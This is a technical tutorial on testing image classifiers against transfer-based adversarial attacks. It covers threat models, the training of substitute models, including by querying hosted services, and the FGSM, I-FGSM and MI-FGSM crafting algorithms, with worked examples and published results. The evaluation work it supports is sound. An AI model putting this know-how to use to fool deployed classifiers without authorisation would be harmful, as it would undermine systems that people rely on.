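# Testing the robustness of image classifiers with MI-FGSM transfer attacks

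## What a transfer attack is and what the attacker knows

A transfer attack makes an image classifier, called the target model, mislabel images without any access to its internals. The attacker uses a second classifier, the substitute model, whose parameters they have, to find small changes to a set of images that make the substitute mislabel them. They then send the altered images to the target model, which mislabels some of them too, often a large share. Developers run the same procedure on their own models to test robustness, meaning how well a classifier labels images correctly after someone has made small changes intended to cause errors. The usual baseline for making the altered images is MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. Many papers call the target model the "victim" and the substitute model the "surrogate".

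### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values, scores each possible class, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct class. The training program decides how to adjust the parameters by computing a gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss. Small steps in those directions can produce an adversarial example, an image that a person would still label correctly but the classifier gets wrong.

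Four pixels are enough to show it. Take a grey image with the values 100, 120, 90 and 110 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a classifier that computes the score

s = 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₃ − 0.2x₄ − 19

and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. For this image s is 9, so the answer is "cat", and suppose that is right. The loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises as s falls. Darkening pixels 1 and 3 lowers s, and so does brightening pixels 2 and 4. Move each of them by 8 and the image becomes 92, 128, 82, 118, the score drops to −2.2, and the answer flips to "dog". There are sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 8, and this is the only one that changes the label.

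Real images have far more pixels, which helps the attacker. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated that changing every pixel by ε can move a linear model's score by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. In the toy case that is 8 × 0.35 × 4 = 11.2. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny changes can add up to a very large change in the score, even though no value moves by more than ε. When they tried the step on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although ε was large, at a quarter of the full pixel range.

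The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures a change. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any pixel value, which is 8 in the example, or 8/255 as a fraction of the scale. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(4 × 64) = 16 in the example. Changing only one pixel, by 16, gives the same L2 size but twice the L-infinity size, so an L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change, while an L-infinity budget makes them spread it across pixels. Most work on transfer attacks fixes an L-infinity budget and looks for the image within it that has the highest loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review with its own benchmark, allow 16/255, while Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, allow 8/255,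 so success rates from the two papers should not be compared.

The attacker's goal matters as much as the budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. These goals are the same when the only classes are cat and dog, but they differ greatly with the thousand classes of ImageNet, the large public photo collection used in most of this research. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 images that five ImageNet networks all classified correctly and altered them using one network at a time. The untargeted attacks reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%, but the targeted attacks made those networks give the chosen label at most 4% of the time.

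### What the attacker takes from the target

A white-box attack uses the target model's own parameters and gradients. In the toy case, the attacker reads the four weights. A black-box attack uses at most the target's outputs. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks into three kinds.

A score-based attack needs the scores that determine the label. The attacker sends an image, which counts as one query, and observes how the scores change as the pixels change. If the toy classifier returns s, brightening the first pixel by 1 raises s from 9 to 9.5, which shows that its weight is 0.5. Three more such queries reveal the other weights. Doing this 150,528 times is impractical, so practical methods search more efficiently. Square Attack, which tries changing square patches at random, needed 2,317 queries per image on average in a comparison by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), *SoK* (short for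 "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review in computer security).

A decision-based attack gets only the label. If the attacker brightens the first pixel and the model still returns "cat", the attacker has learned almost nothing. These attacks therefore usually start from another image that already has the wrong label and move towards the original while keeping that label. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% with 10,000 queries, a budget at which attacks that get full scores nearly always succeed.

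In a transfer attack, the attacker needs nothing from the target while making the images. Suppose the attacker has a substitute whose score is 0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.3x₃ − 0.1x₄ − 44. Its weights differ from the target's, but it also labels the original "cat", and each weight has the same sign as its counterpart. The step of 8 therefore produces the same altered image, which scores −1.6 on the substitute and −2.2 on the target, so the attack transfers. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) also defines transfer as a case where an image that fools the substitute fools the target too. A transfer attack can easily fail. If the substitute's fourth weight had been positive, the attacker would have darkened the fourth pixel, the target's score would have fallen only to 1, and the target would still have answered "cat".

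### The threat model as a list

The term "black-box" describes what the attacker lacks but gives little information about what they have. Researchers who work on malware detectors got around this by listing the components of the attacker's knowledge. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, the list contains the training data, the features and the trained classifier, and a hat over a component means that the attacker has only an approximation of it. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) adds the learning algorithm and distinguishes an attacker who lacks the data from one who has the data but lacks the algorithm. Listing the components is useful because papers use the terms inconsistently. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* calls limited-knowledge attacks "black-box", while *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey, calls them "gray-box".

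For an image classifier, an evaluator has to fill in at least these entries:

- Architecture: whether the attacker knows what type of network the target is. Suya and colleagues note that identifying it can raise success, especially if the attacker's data resemble the target's. It is no guarantee, since Liu and colleagues found that images made on VGG-16, an older design, fooled ResNet-50 at least as often as images made on two larger ResNets.
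- Training data: whether the attacker has the target's own training set, fresh images of the same sort, or merely something similar.
- Label set: whether both models sort images into the same classes. A substitute with different classes forces the attacker to guess which of its labels correspond to which of the target's.
- Preprocessing: what resizing, cropping or compression happens before the target classifies an image, and whether the attacker can copy it. Any of these can wipe out part of a carefully placed change.
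- Defence: whether the target has one, such as adversarial training (training on adversarial images made during training), and whether the attacker may build the same defence into the substitute. A defence that works only by spoiling the target's gradients, known as gradient masking, leaves the substitute's gradients intact.
- Queries: how many the attacker may send before the final image, and what each one returns.
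- Budget and goal: the norm, the value of ε, and whether the attack is targeted.

Zimmer and Karame show how much measured robustness can depend on the entry for queries. They tested classifiers against a transfer attack that used ten substitutes with various architectures, and against Square Attack with a limit of 500 queries, both at 8/255. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, improved robustness to the transfer attack by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to Square Attack by up to 28%. Because both are black-box attacks, a developer could change the learning rate in either direction and truthfully claim better black-box robustness.

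### How much "black-box" covers

Suya and colleagues went through 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what each one assumes. Their taxonomy has four dimensions.

| Dimension | Levels, from least to most access |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final image | none; interactive |
| What a query returns | label only; scores for the top few classes; scores for all classes |
| Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training distribution | none; partial; complete |
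| Amount of such data at the start | too little to train a useful model; enough |

The taxonomy treats pretrained models as a secondary question. An attacker who downloads one benefits from its training data even without having any images, so the taxonomy classifies the attack by how much that data overlaps with the target's training data.

Black-box attacks can differ greatly in what the attacker can do. A malware author trying to get past a scanner on someone else's computer cannot test anything first. An attacker who has the whole model on their own machine, encrypted inside a secure part of the processor, can query it all day for full scores. Between these extremes, small additions to what the attacker has also matter a good deal. When Suya and colleagues gave an attacker using the Square Attack four substitute models, and had the attacker send transferred images first and search only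 where those failed, the average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117.

The published attacks fall into only a few of the cells. Only one was designed for scores on the top few classes, which is what many commercial services return. None of the transfer attacks assumed plenty of data with partial or no overlap, a situation the survey calls perhaps the most realistic. MI-FGSM and most of its descendants share one cell, in which the attacker makes no queries and has no data of their own, but has a ready-made substitute model whose training distribution completely matches the target's. The standard transfer test therefore rules out queries but gives the attacker a large advantage through the substitute's training data.

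### How transfer became a standard test

Experiments on handwritten digits first showed that images altered to fool one network can also fool another, even one trained on different images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and trained a third on the other. They then made the smallest changes they could find, by L2 size, that fooled the first network. The second network misclassified 26.2% of these images and the third only 5.9%, not far above the 2.4% that random noise of similar size caused. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3% errors.

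Nobody turned this into an attack on a hosted service until 2016. Earlier attackers had needed either the target's internals or a large labelled training set of their own. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed only the labels the target returned for their queries. They trained a substitute model on those labels and used it to craft adversarial images. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used 800 queries and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

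Liu and colleagues pointed out that the researchers in these demonstrations had an advantage because they had supplied the hosted models' training data themselves. Liu's team sent altered ImageNet photos to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. They did not train a substitute on its answers. In targeted attacks, 57% of the images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks together received labels unrelated to their true content. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, received labels close to the chosen target. These figures are rough, because Liu's team tested 100 images per method and judged the labels by eye.

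The convenience is easy to see from here. The attacker needs no gradients from the target and few or no queries, and queries cost money, run into rate limits and may attract attention. The target does not even have to have gradients. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits, offers no slope to follow, yet in the experiments of Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow a tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits they had altered using logistic regression, a simple linear model. (The budget was again about a quarter of the pixel range. Their neural network held up much better: it misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images, depending on the type of model they had used to make them, neural networks included.)

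Transfer attacks are also useful to evaluators because the same altered images can be reused on many models. Wang and colleagues alter 1,000 images using one ResNet-50, then test them on seven other networks and five defences. With a white-box attack, they would have had to make new images for each.

In most published tests, the substitute and the target were trained on the same public images, but real attackers rarely have the target's training data. Suya and colleagues expect that an outsider could collect many roughly similar images from the internet, but could rarely sample from the private distribution used to train a commercial model. They also cite work in which removing the overlap between the two training sets considerably reduced the attack's success. A transfer rate measured from one ImageNet network to another is therefore probably higher than an outsider would get against a target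 trained on private data.

Giving the substitute the target's own training data may overstate what the attacker knows, but for a defender that is the safer error. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* argues for the extreme case of this precaution. Attackers are unlikely to obtain the trained parameters, but assuming that they have them gives an upper bound on the damage and a reference point for every weaker attacker. Using the target's training data covers only the attacker's knowledge of that data. The test can still understate the risk if the crafting method is weak or the substitute is poorly chosen, and it does not cover an attacker who can make 500 queries. Keeping the training set private also gives a company little assurance, since Clarifai's was private and transfer attacks still fooled its classifier.

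## Obtaining and training the substitute model

An attacker can download a pretrained substitute or train one on the target's own training data, on images they label by querying the target, or on images they collect themselves. An evaluator who owns the target can do any of these, so the choice depends on which attacker they want to imitate.

### Downloading a pretrained model

Most published tests use a downloaded model as the substitute, so the evaluator doesn't have to train one. The evaluator picks a public classifier with the same classes as the target, loads it with the preprocessing its publishers specify, and computes gradients on it. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) took all ten networks in their benchmark from timm, an open-source collection of image models, and used each in turn as the substitute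 for attacks on the others.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the target except its training data, and so does not know its preprocessing. They found that earlier tests often wrongly fed altered images straight into the target, skipping the resizing and cropping that a deployed model would apply. When they put those steps back, for images crafted on a ResNet-50 with I-FGSM (which takes several small steps along the sign of the gradient), the targets' average accuracy rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. The difference is small, but the steps are easy to include. For the substitute, they advise resizing each image to the default input size without cropping it, because cropping would leave the border pixels with no gradient, and the target may well use those pixels.

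### Training a new model on the same data

A developer testing their own classifier can train a substitute network on the classifier's training set. They can keep the target's architecture and change only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training images, or use another architecture. Keeping the architecture simulates an attacker who has the training data and knows the architecture but not the parameters.

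Training time depends mostly on the dataset. In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. One pass through the training images took 39.6 seconds on a single graphics card of the time, so their 100 passes come to 66 minutes. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, and they are much larger, which largely explains why people working on ImageNet download their substitutes rather than train them.

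### Training on the target's answers

An attacker who has almost no data can use the target to label images for them. The difficulty is deciding which images to send. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels per pixel can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, so trying them all is out of the question. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but the substitutes did not learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They then started from a few real images and used the half-trained substitute to choose the rest. Their procedure, Jacobian-based augmentation, has five steps:

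1. Collect a small set of images of the right sort, for instance ten of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image.
3. Send each image x to the target and record the label it returns, O(x).
4. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from every image in the set with x' = x + λ·sign(J[O(x)]), add the new images to the set, and return to step 3, sending only the new ones.

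J is the substitute's Jacobian, a table of how fast each class output changes with each pixel, and J[O(x)] is the row for the class the target predicted. The formula requires no other information from the target. The step size λ was 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The four-pixel image from the previous section has values 100, 120, 90 and 110, and the target labels it "cat". The substitute's score for "cat" rises with pixels 1 and 3 and falls with pixels 2 and 4, so a step of 10 gives 110, 110, 100, 100. The target's score rises from 9 to 23 and the label is still "cat", so the attacker learns little. A step of −10 gives 90, 130, 80, 120, the target's score falls to −5, and the label changes to "dog". The attacker then has two nearby images with different labels and knows that the boundary runs between them.

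In a follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds helps. After nine rounds, a substitute trained with a fixed sign gave the same label as a neural-network target on 78.01% of test digits, compared with 89.28% for one trained with alternating signs. They attribute the improvement to clipping, which undoes the change when repeated steps in one direction push pixels past the end of the scale. The toy case suggests a second reason, since the backward step is the one that finds the boundary.

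Each round doubles the training set, so n starting images and ρ rounds require n·2^ρ queries. With 150 images and six rounds, the total is 150 × 64 = 9,600 queries, all but 150 of them for synthetic images. Four more rounds would bring the total to 153,600, which would be expensive on a metered service.

To stop the doubling, Papernot's team ran the first σ rounds as before, then made new images from only κ members of the set in each later round. They picked these by reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items from a list and gives every item the same chance. The total number of queries becomes n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the same 150 images and six rounds need 150 × 8 + 400 × 3 = 2,400 queries, a quarter of the original number. The substitute gets somewhat worse. In the nine-round comparison, agreement fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, still above the plain version's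 78.01%.

### What the original experiments found

These experiments are now a decade old, and most of them used handwritten digits. For the attack on MetaMind's hosted network, Papernot and colleagues began with 150 digits from the MNIST test set. Their substitute reached only 81.20% accuracy, against 94.97% for the target, but the attack still achieved the 84.24% misclassification rate. They then repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This second substitute took 6,400 queries to train and reached 67.00% accuracy, and the target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images made with it.

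The experiments on the classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google started from 100 test digits and varied the number of queries. The figures are the percentages of altered digits that each classifier got wrong.

| Target | Type of substitute | 800 queries | 6,400 queries | 2,000 queries, with alternating signs and reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | neural network | 87.44 | 96.78 | 95.68 |
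| Amazon | logistic regression | 96.19 | 96.43 | 95.83 |
| Google | neural network | 84.50 | 97.17 | 91.57 |
| Google | logistic regression | 88.94 | 92.05 | 97.72 |

Logistic regression did well against Amazon with only 800 queries because Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, as the team learned from the documentation. The refinements kept most of the improvement from the extra queries while using less than a third as many queries.

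These percentages aren't comparable with modern results because the budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, more than nine times the 8/255 that is common today. The team also tried a harder task, attacking a classifier of their own that was trained on 43 types of German traffic sign. It misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial images at the same budget. For this task they started with 500 or 1,000 photographs, so the formula gives 32,000 or 64,000 queries.

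### Whether the method needs confidences

Papernot and colleagues' method for training a substitute needs only labels from the target. They assumed an attacker who sees nothing else, and they discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service also returned. Some later descriptions wrongly say that the method requires the target's full prediction confidences, including *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced MI-FGSM.

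Dong and colleagues also object, with better reason, that the method needs an enormous number of queries on a dataset such as ImageNet. Starting with ten images for each of 1,000 classes and doubling the set six times would take 640,000 queries. Reservoir sampling with the same settings would cut this to 81,200, but 400 new images a round is less than one for every two classes, and the digit experiments give no reason to think that would be enough.

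Confidence scores help an attacker who can get them. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) added noise to copies of the images they planned to attack, collected the target's logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) for those copies, and trained a substitute to reproduce them. A little noise seldom changes a label, but it does shift the logits, and the shifts show which directions lower the score of the correct class. One demonstration used 2,100 copies of each of 100 digits, or 210,000 inputs, so the more detailed outputs did not mean fewer queries. The method was designed for targets defended by gradient masking and assumes a different threat model from Papernot's.

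An attacker with more suitable data needs fewer queries. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, compared several ways of copying a model through its answers. An attacker with plenty of unlabelled images from the right domain needed fewer than 10,000 labels on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Jacobian-based augmentation, which starts from a handful of images, needed 10,000 to 80,000 on MNIST and up to 150,000 on CIFAR-10. An attacker with only synthetic images needed 2 million queries on MNIST and 20 million on CIFAR-10, and also needed logits. To make copying harder, Dziedzic and colleagues propose that the service require users to solve a computational puzzle before they see each answer, with harder puzzles for users whose queries reveal more about the model. They estimate that this would multiply an attacker's computation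 by up to 100 and at most double an ordinary user's.

### Collecting separate data

An attacker who has no access to the target's training data and does not want to query the target can collect images from the web. They choose some classes, download photographs, remove those that do not match their labels, and train the substitute on the rest. The attacker must know roughly what the target classifies, and this approach takes more labour than computing.

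Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, tested how well this works. To avoid the usual overlap with the target's training data, they wrote a crawler that collected about 2 million images from Flickr, Google and similar services. They chose 25 outdoor classes, such as tanks, koalas and submarines, then checked the images by hand and removed about a quarter of them. They trained substitutes with 2, 14 or 25 classes, using about 1,000 images per class. The 25-class networks were 78.5% to 83.9% accurate on held-out scraped images.

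The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2, all pretrained on ImageNet. Instead of using MI-FGSM, Jalwana's team trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a pattern meant to fool the substitutes when added to any image. The targets' accuracy fell by 20.51% on average with a single two-class substitute, and by 33.63% with three two-class substitutes together. The table gives the drops for larger sets of classes, beside those from ImageNet substitutes that shared the targets' data and classes.

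| Substitutes attacked together | Scraped images, 14 classes | Scraped images, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared data and classes inflate transfer results, and the last column is indeed the highest in every row. But I think it matters more to a defender that an attacker with some 25,000 photographs from the web could do most of the damage they would have done with ImageNet's full training set.

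However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the ImageNet substitutes also had 40 times as many classes. The number of classes clearly matters, because with the first set of networks, going from 14 to 25 scraped classes added more than 13 points without any overlap in data. Jalwana's team also evaluated the attack on only six classes. ImageNet's photographs came from the web too, so the scraped images probably resemble them more closely than any images an outsider could find would resemble a hospital's scans.

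The same team tried adding queries. They altered an image towards another class and repeatedly halved the change, querying the target each time, until they had two similar images on either side of the target's boundary between the classes. Training two-class substitutes on 10,000 such images per class improved the attack by 5.1%, a small gain for so many queries.

### What makes a good substitute

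Once a substitute is reasonably good, its accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to how well its adversarial images will transfer. In the traffic-sign experiment, Papernot and colleagues had one substitute with 60.12% accuracy and others with 71.42%, and adversarial images from the less accurate one transferred as well or better. They concluded that accuracy and transfer have no strong correlation.

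In their own digit experiments, however, accuracy and transfer had a correlation of about 0.88 across nine substitutes with different architectures trained against one target. Architecture explains most of this correlation. The substitute with the target's own architecture was the most accurate, and the target misclassified 75.74% of the adversarial images made with it. The three substitutes without convolutional layers were the least accurate and had the lowest transfer rates, from 43.48% to 54.45%. The other five were convolutional networks that differed from the target in size and depth. Their transfer rates were between 61.17% and 65.95%, and the more accurate ones did no better than the others. The attacker should therefore use the same broad type of architecture as the target, but does not need an exact match.

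The choice of substitute can matter more on modern networks than this suggests. Li and colleagues found that transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another, generally made better substitutes than convolutional networks for attacks that modify how the gradient is computed. An evaluator who uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, out of habit may therefore run a weaker test than necessary. Dziedzic and colleagues warn that a substitute shallower than the target can give worse results.

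Agreement is the share of images to which the substitute and the target give the same label, right or wrong. Copying the target's mistakes raises agreement but lowers accuracy. Jacobian-based augmentation is meant to increase agreement. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, neural-network substitutes trained with both refinements agreed with most types of target on 77% to 83% of test digits, but with a decision tree on only 48.62%. An attacker must use up queries to measure agreement, while an evaluator can measure it freely. Agreement is an indirect measure of how well an attack will transfer, because transfer depends on whether the two models' gradients point in similar directions, and models can agree on every clean image without having similar gradients.

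Training the substitute on the target's own training images helps, but other images from the same source may be enough. Papernot and colleagues split the MNIST training data into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000 digits and trained a neural network on each. At the usual, large perturbation budget of 0.3, every network misclassified at least 49% of the adversarial images crafted on any of the others. When they repeated this with logistic regression models, every misclassification rate was above 94%.

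A final option is to give the substitute light adversarial training. Li and colleagues include one such method, RFA, among those that improve the substitute instead of the attack. The idea is that a network trained to withstand tiny changes has to rely on patterns that survive them, and other networks are more likely to use those patterns too. The changes used in training should be small. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against changes of up to 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 92.3% after normal training. It still labelled 47.0% of images correctly under a strong white-box attack at the same budget, so nearly half the images crafted on it would not fool even the substitute. Training also took 6.5 times as long. A training budget well below the attack's own avoids most of these problems. An evaluator can check whether it helps by crafting images on a normal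 and a slightly robust substitute and comparing the target's accuracy on each set.

### Using two substitutes

Because no one knows which architecture an attacker will choose, a common protocol uses two substitutes, one with the target's architecture and one with a different architecture. Addepalli and colleagues did this on three datasets. For CIFAR-10, where every target was a ResNet-18, they crafted images on a VGG-19 and on another ResNet-18. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, with ε = 8/255. They reported the target's accuracy separately for each substitute, unlike in an attack on several substitutes at once.

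Sharing the target's architecture appeared to give the substitute a large advantage only when the target was trained normally. That target kept an accuracy of 36.11% on the images from the VGG-19 and 15.97% on those from the ResNet-18, which shared its architecture. A target trained on blends of pairs of images scored 42.67% and 43.41%, respectively, and an adversarially trained one scored 80.24% and 80.53%.

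The normally trained ResNet-18 scored 16.0% under white-box FGSM, which matches the lower figure of 15.97% after rounding. The "substitute" may therefore have been the target itself, which would make the lower figure a white-box result. Sharing both an architecture and a training method could also produce a real advantage, but the result would be unlikely to match the white-box figure so closely. Either way, an evaluator should train the matching substitute with a new seed and confirm that its parameters differ from the target's.

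### Checks before crafting

Two quick measurements on the substitute catch most mistakes. The first is its clean accuracy on the test images, which should match the published figure or the one from its own training. A pretrained network loaded with the wrong colour scaling or a shuffled list of classes still produces normal-looking gradients, but the images crafted from them will be weak, so the target will seem robust.

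The other measurement is the white-box success rate, the share of crafted images that fool the substitute itself. It should be close to 100% for a multi-step attack on a normally trained network. Dong and colleagues crafted images on four ImageNet networks, and both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM had success rates of at least 98.5% on all four, compared with 55.3% to 72.9% for single-step FGSM. A multi-step attack that does no better than single-step FGSM on a normally trained network probably has a bug, such as a step in the wrong direction or an error in the clipping. The success rate will be lower on a substitute with some adversarial training even when the attack works correctly, so the evaluator should compare it with that substitute's known robustness.

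Gradient masking in the substitute can also cause a low rate. Addepalli and colleagues trained a network on single-step adversarial images, and its accuracy was higher on FGSM images (96.9%) than on clean ones (92.9%). An attack with seven small steps reduced its accuracy to 0.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look nearly invulnerable, and using it as the substitute in an FGSM attack would have produced almost harmless images.

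A substitute that passes both checks may still not be a good one. All four of Dong's networks passed easily, but when the target was ResNet-152, MI-FGSM succeeded on 35.6% of the images made with Inception v3 and 50.6% of those made with Inception-ResNet v2.

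## Crafting the adversarial images with MI-FGSM

MI-FGSM alters an image in a short loop, usually of ten passes. On each pass, the evaluator computes the substitute's gradient at the current image, adds it to a running sum of the earlier gradients, and moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction of the sum's sign. The method developed from two simpler ones, first FGSM and then I-FGSM, with one change at each step.

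### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 with this formula:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L is the substitute's loss. The sign function turns each pixel's gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0 if the gradient is zero), so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack on the cat-and-dog classifier used FGSM to move four pixels by 8 each.

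The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient. This makes sense if the loss is roughly linear near x, because under an L-infinity budget even a pixel with a tiny gradient is then worth changing by the full amount allowed. The method needs only one gradient computation per image. Goodfellow's team used it on a maxout network, a type of neural network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

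The linear assumption becomes less accurate as ε grows, because a gradient computed at the original image may point the wrong way once pixels have changed by 16 grey levels. When Dong and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 40, FGSM's success rate on the substitute itself eventually fell, even though a larger budget can only make the attacker's task easier.

### Several steps: I-FGSM

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this and called it the basic iterative method. Most later papers call it I-FGSM:

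x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Their experiments used a step size α of 1 grey level and set the number of steps T to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, slightly more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget. Later work on transfer mostly sets α = ε/T, so a pixel reaches the edge only if it moves in the same direction at every step.

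Clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid range from 0 to 255. For a pixel with original value x and proposed new value v, the rule is

clip(v) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, v))

With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 252 must stay between 244 and 255. When α = ε/T and the attack starts from the original image, no pixel can change by more than ε, so only the limits of 0 and 255 take effect. An attacker needs the whole rule when taking extra steps or when starting from a random point within ε of the original image, as in PGD (projected gradient descent), a close relative of I-FGSM.

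Dong and colleagues' MI-FGSM algorithm relies on the step size α = ε/T to keep the perturbation within ε and contains no clipping, so anyone who copies it has to add a step that clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) includes the full clipping rule.

### Adding momentum: MI-FGSM

I-FGSM is far better than FGSM at fooling the substitute, but its images usually transfer worse. Dong and colleagues set out to fix this with momentum, a standard technique from the training of neural networks. Their method replaces the current gradient with a running sum g, which starts at zero:

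gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁))

The symbol ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, so the division gives every gradient a total size of 1 before it is added to the sum. I-FGSM doesn't need this step because it uses only the signs. In a sum, though, one very large gradient would outweigh the others. For example, the cat-and-dog classifier's loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of the loss with respect to the score s is about 0.0001 at the original image, where s is 9, and 0.9 at the altered one, where s is −2.2. The gradient is thus some 7,000 times larger once the classifier has changed its answer, and without the division the early gradients would add almost nothing to the sum.

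Dong and colleagues say that the gradient can be divided by any norm. Some programs divide it by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum. This produces the same images because it multiplies every term in the running sum by the same positive number, which doesn't change the signs.

The decay factor μ sets how much old gradients count. A gradient from k steps ago has a weight of μᵏ, so with μ = 0.5 its weight falls to an eighth after three steps. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, the usual choice, every gradient so far counts equally. Above 1, older gradients count more than newer ones. In a run of ten steps with μ = 2, the first gradient ends with a weight of 512, more than the other nine combined.

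Momentum barely increases memory use or running time. The program stores one extra array the size of the image, and in a timing test by Tao and colleagues, ten steps took 20.7 seconds with I-FGSM and 20.9 seconds with MI-FGSM.

### A worked example

The table shows an example for an image of three pixels, all well away from 0 and 255, with ε = 8, T = 4, α = 2 and μ = 1. The second column gives the assumed normalised gradients at the four steps. The I-FGSM and MI-FGSM columns give the total change to each pixel up to that step.

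| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM | Running sum g | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) | (2, 2, −2) | (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) | (2, 2, −2) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0, 4, 0) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) | (4, 4, 0) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.4, −0.2) | (2, 6, −2) | (0.7, 1.2, −0.1) | (6, 6, −2) |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.4, −0.3) | (0, 8, −4) | (0.4, 1.6, −0.4) | (8, 8, −4) |

The methods differ only on the first pixel. Its gradient changes sign at every step, so I-FGSM moves it back and forth and leaves it where it began. But the positive gradients are larger than the negative ones, so the running sum stays positive and MI-FGSM moves the pixel up by the full 8. Momentum does not prevent every reversal. On the third pixel, the gradient of 0.3 at step 2 outweighs the −0.2 before it, so MI-FGSM reverses the pixel's direction for one step, as I-FGSM does.

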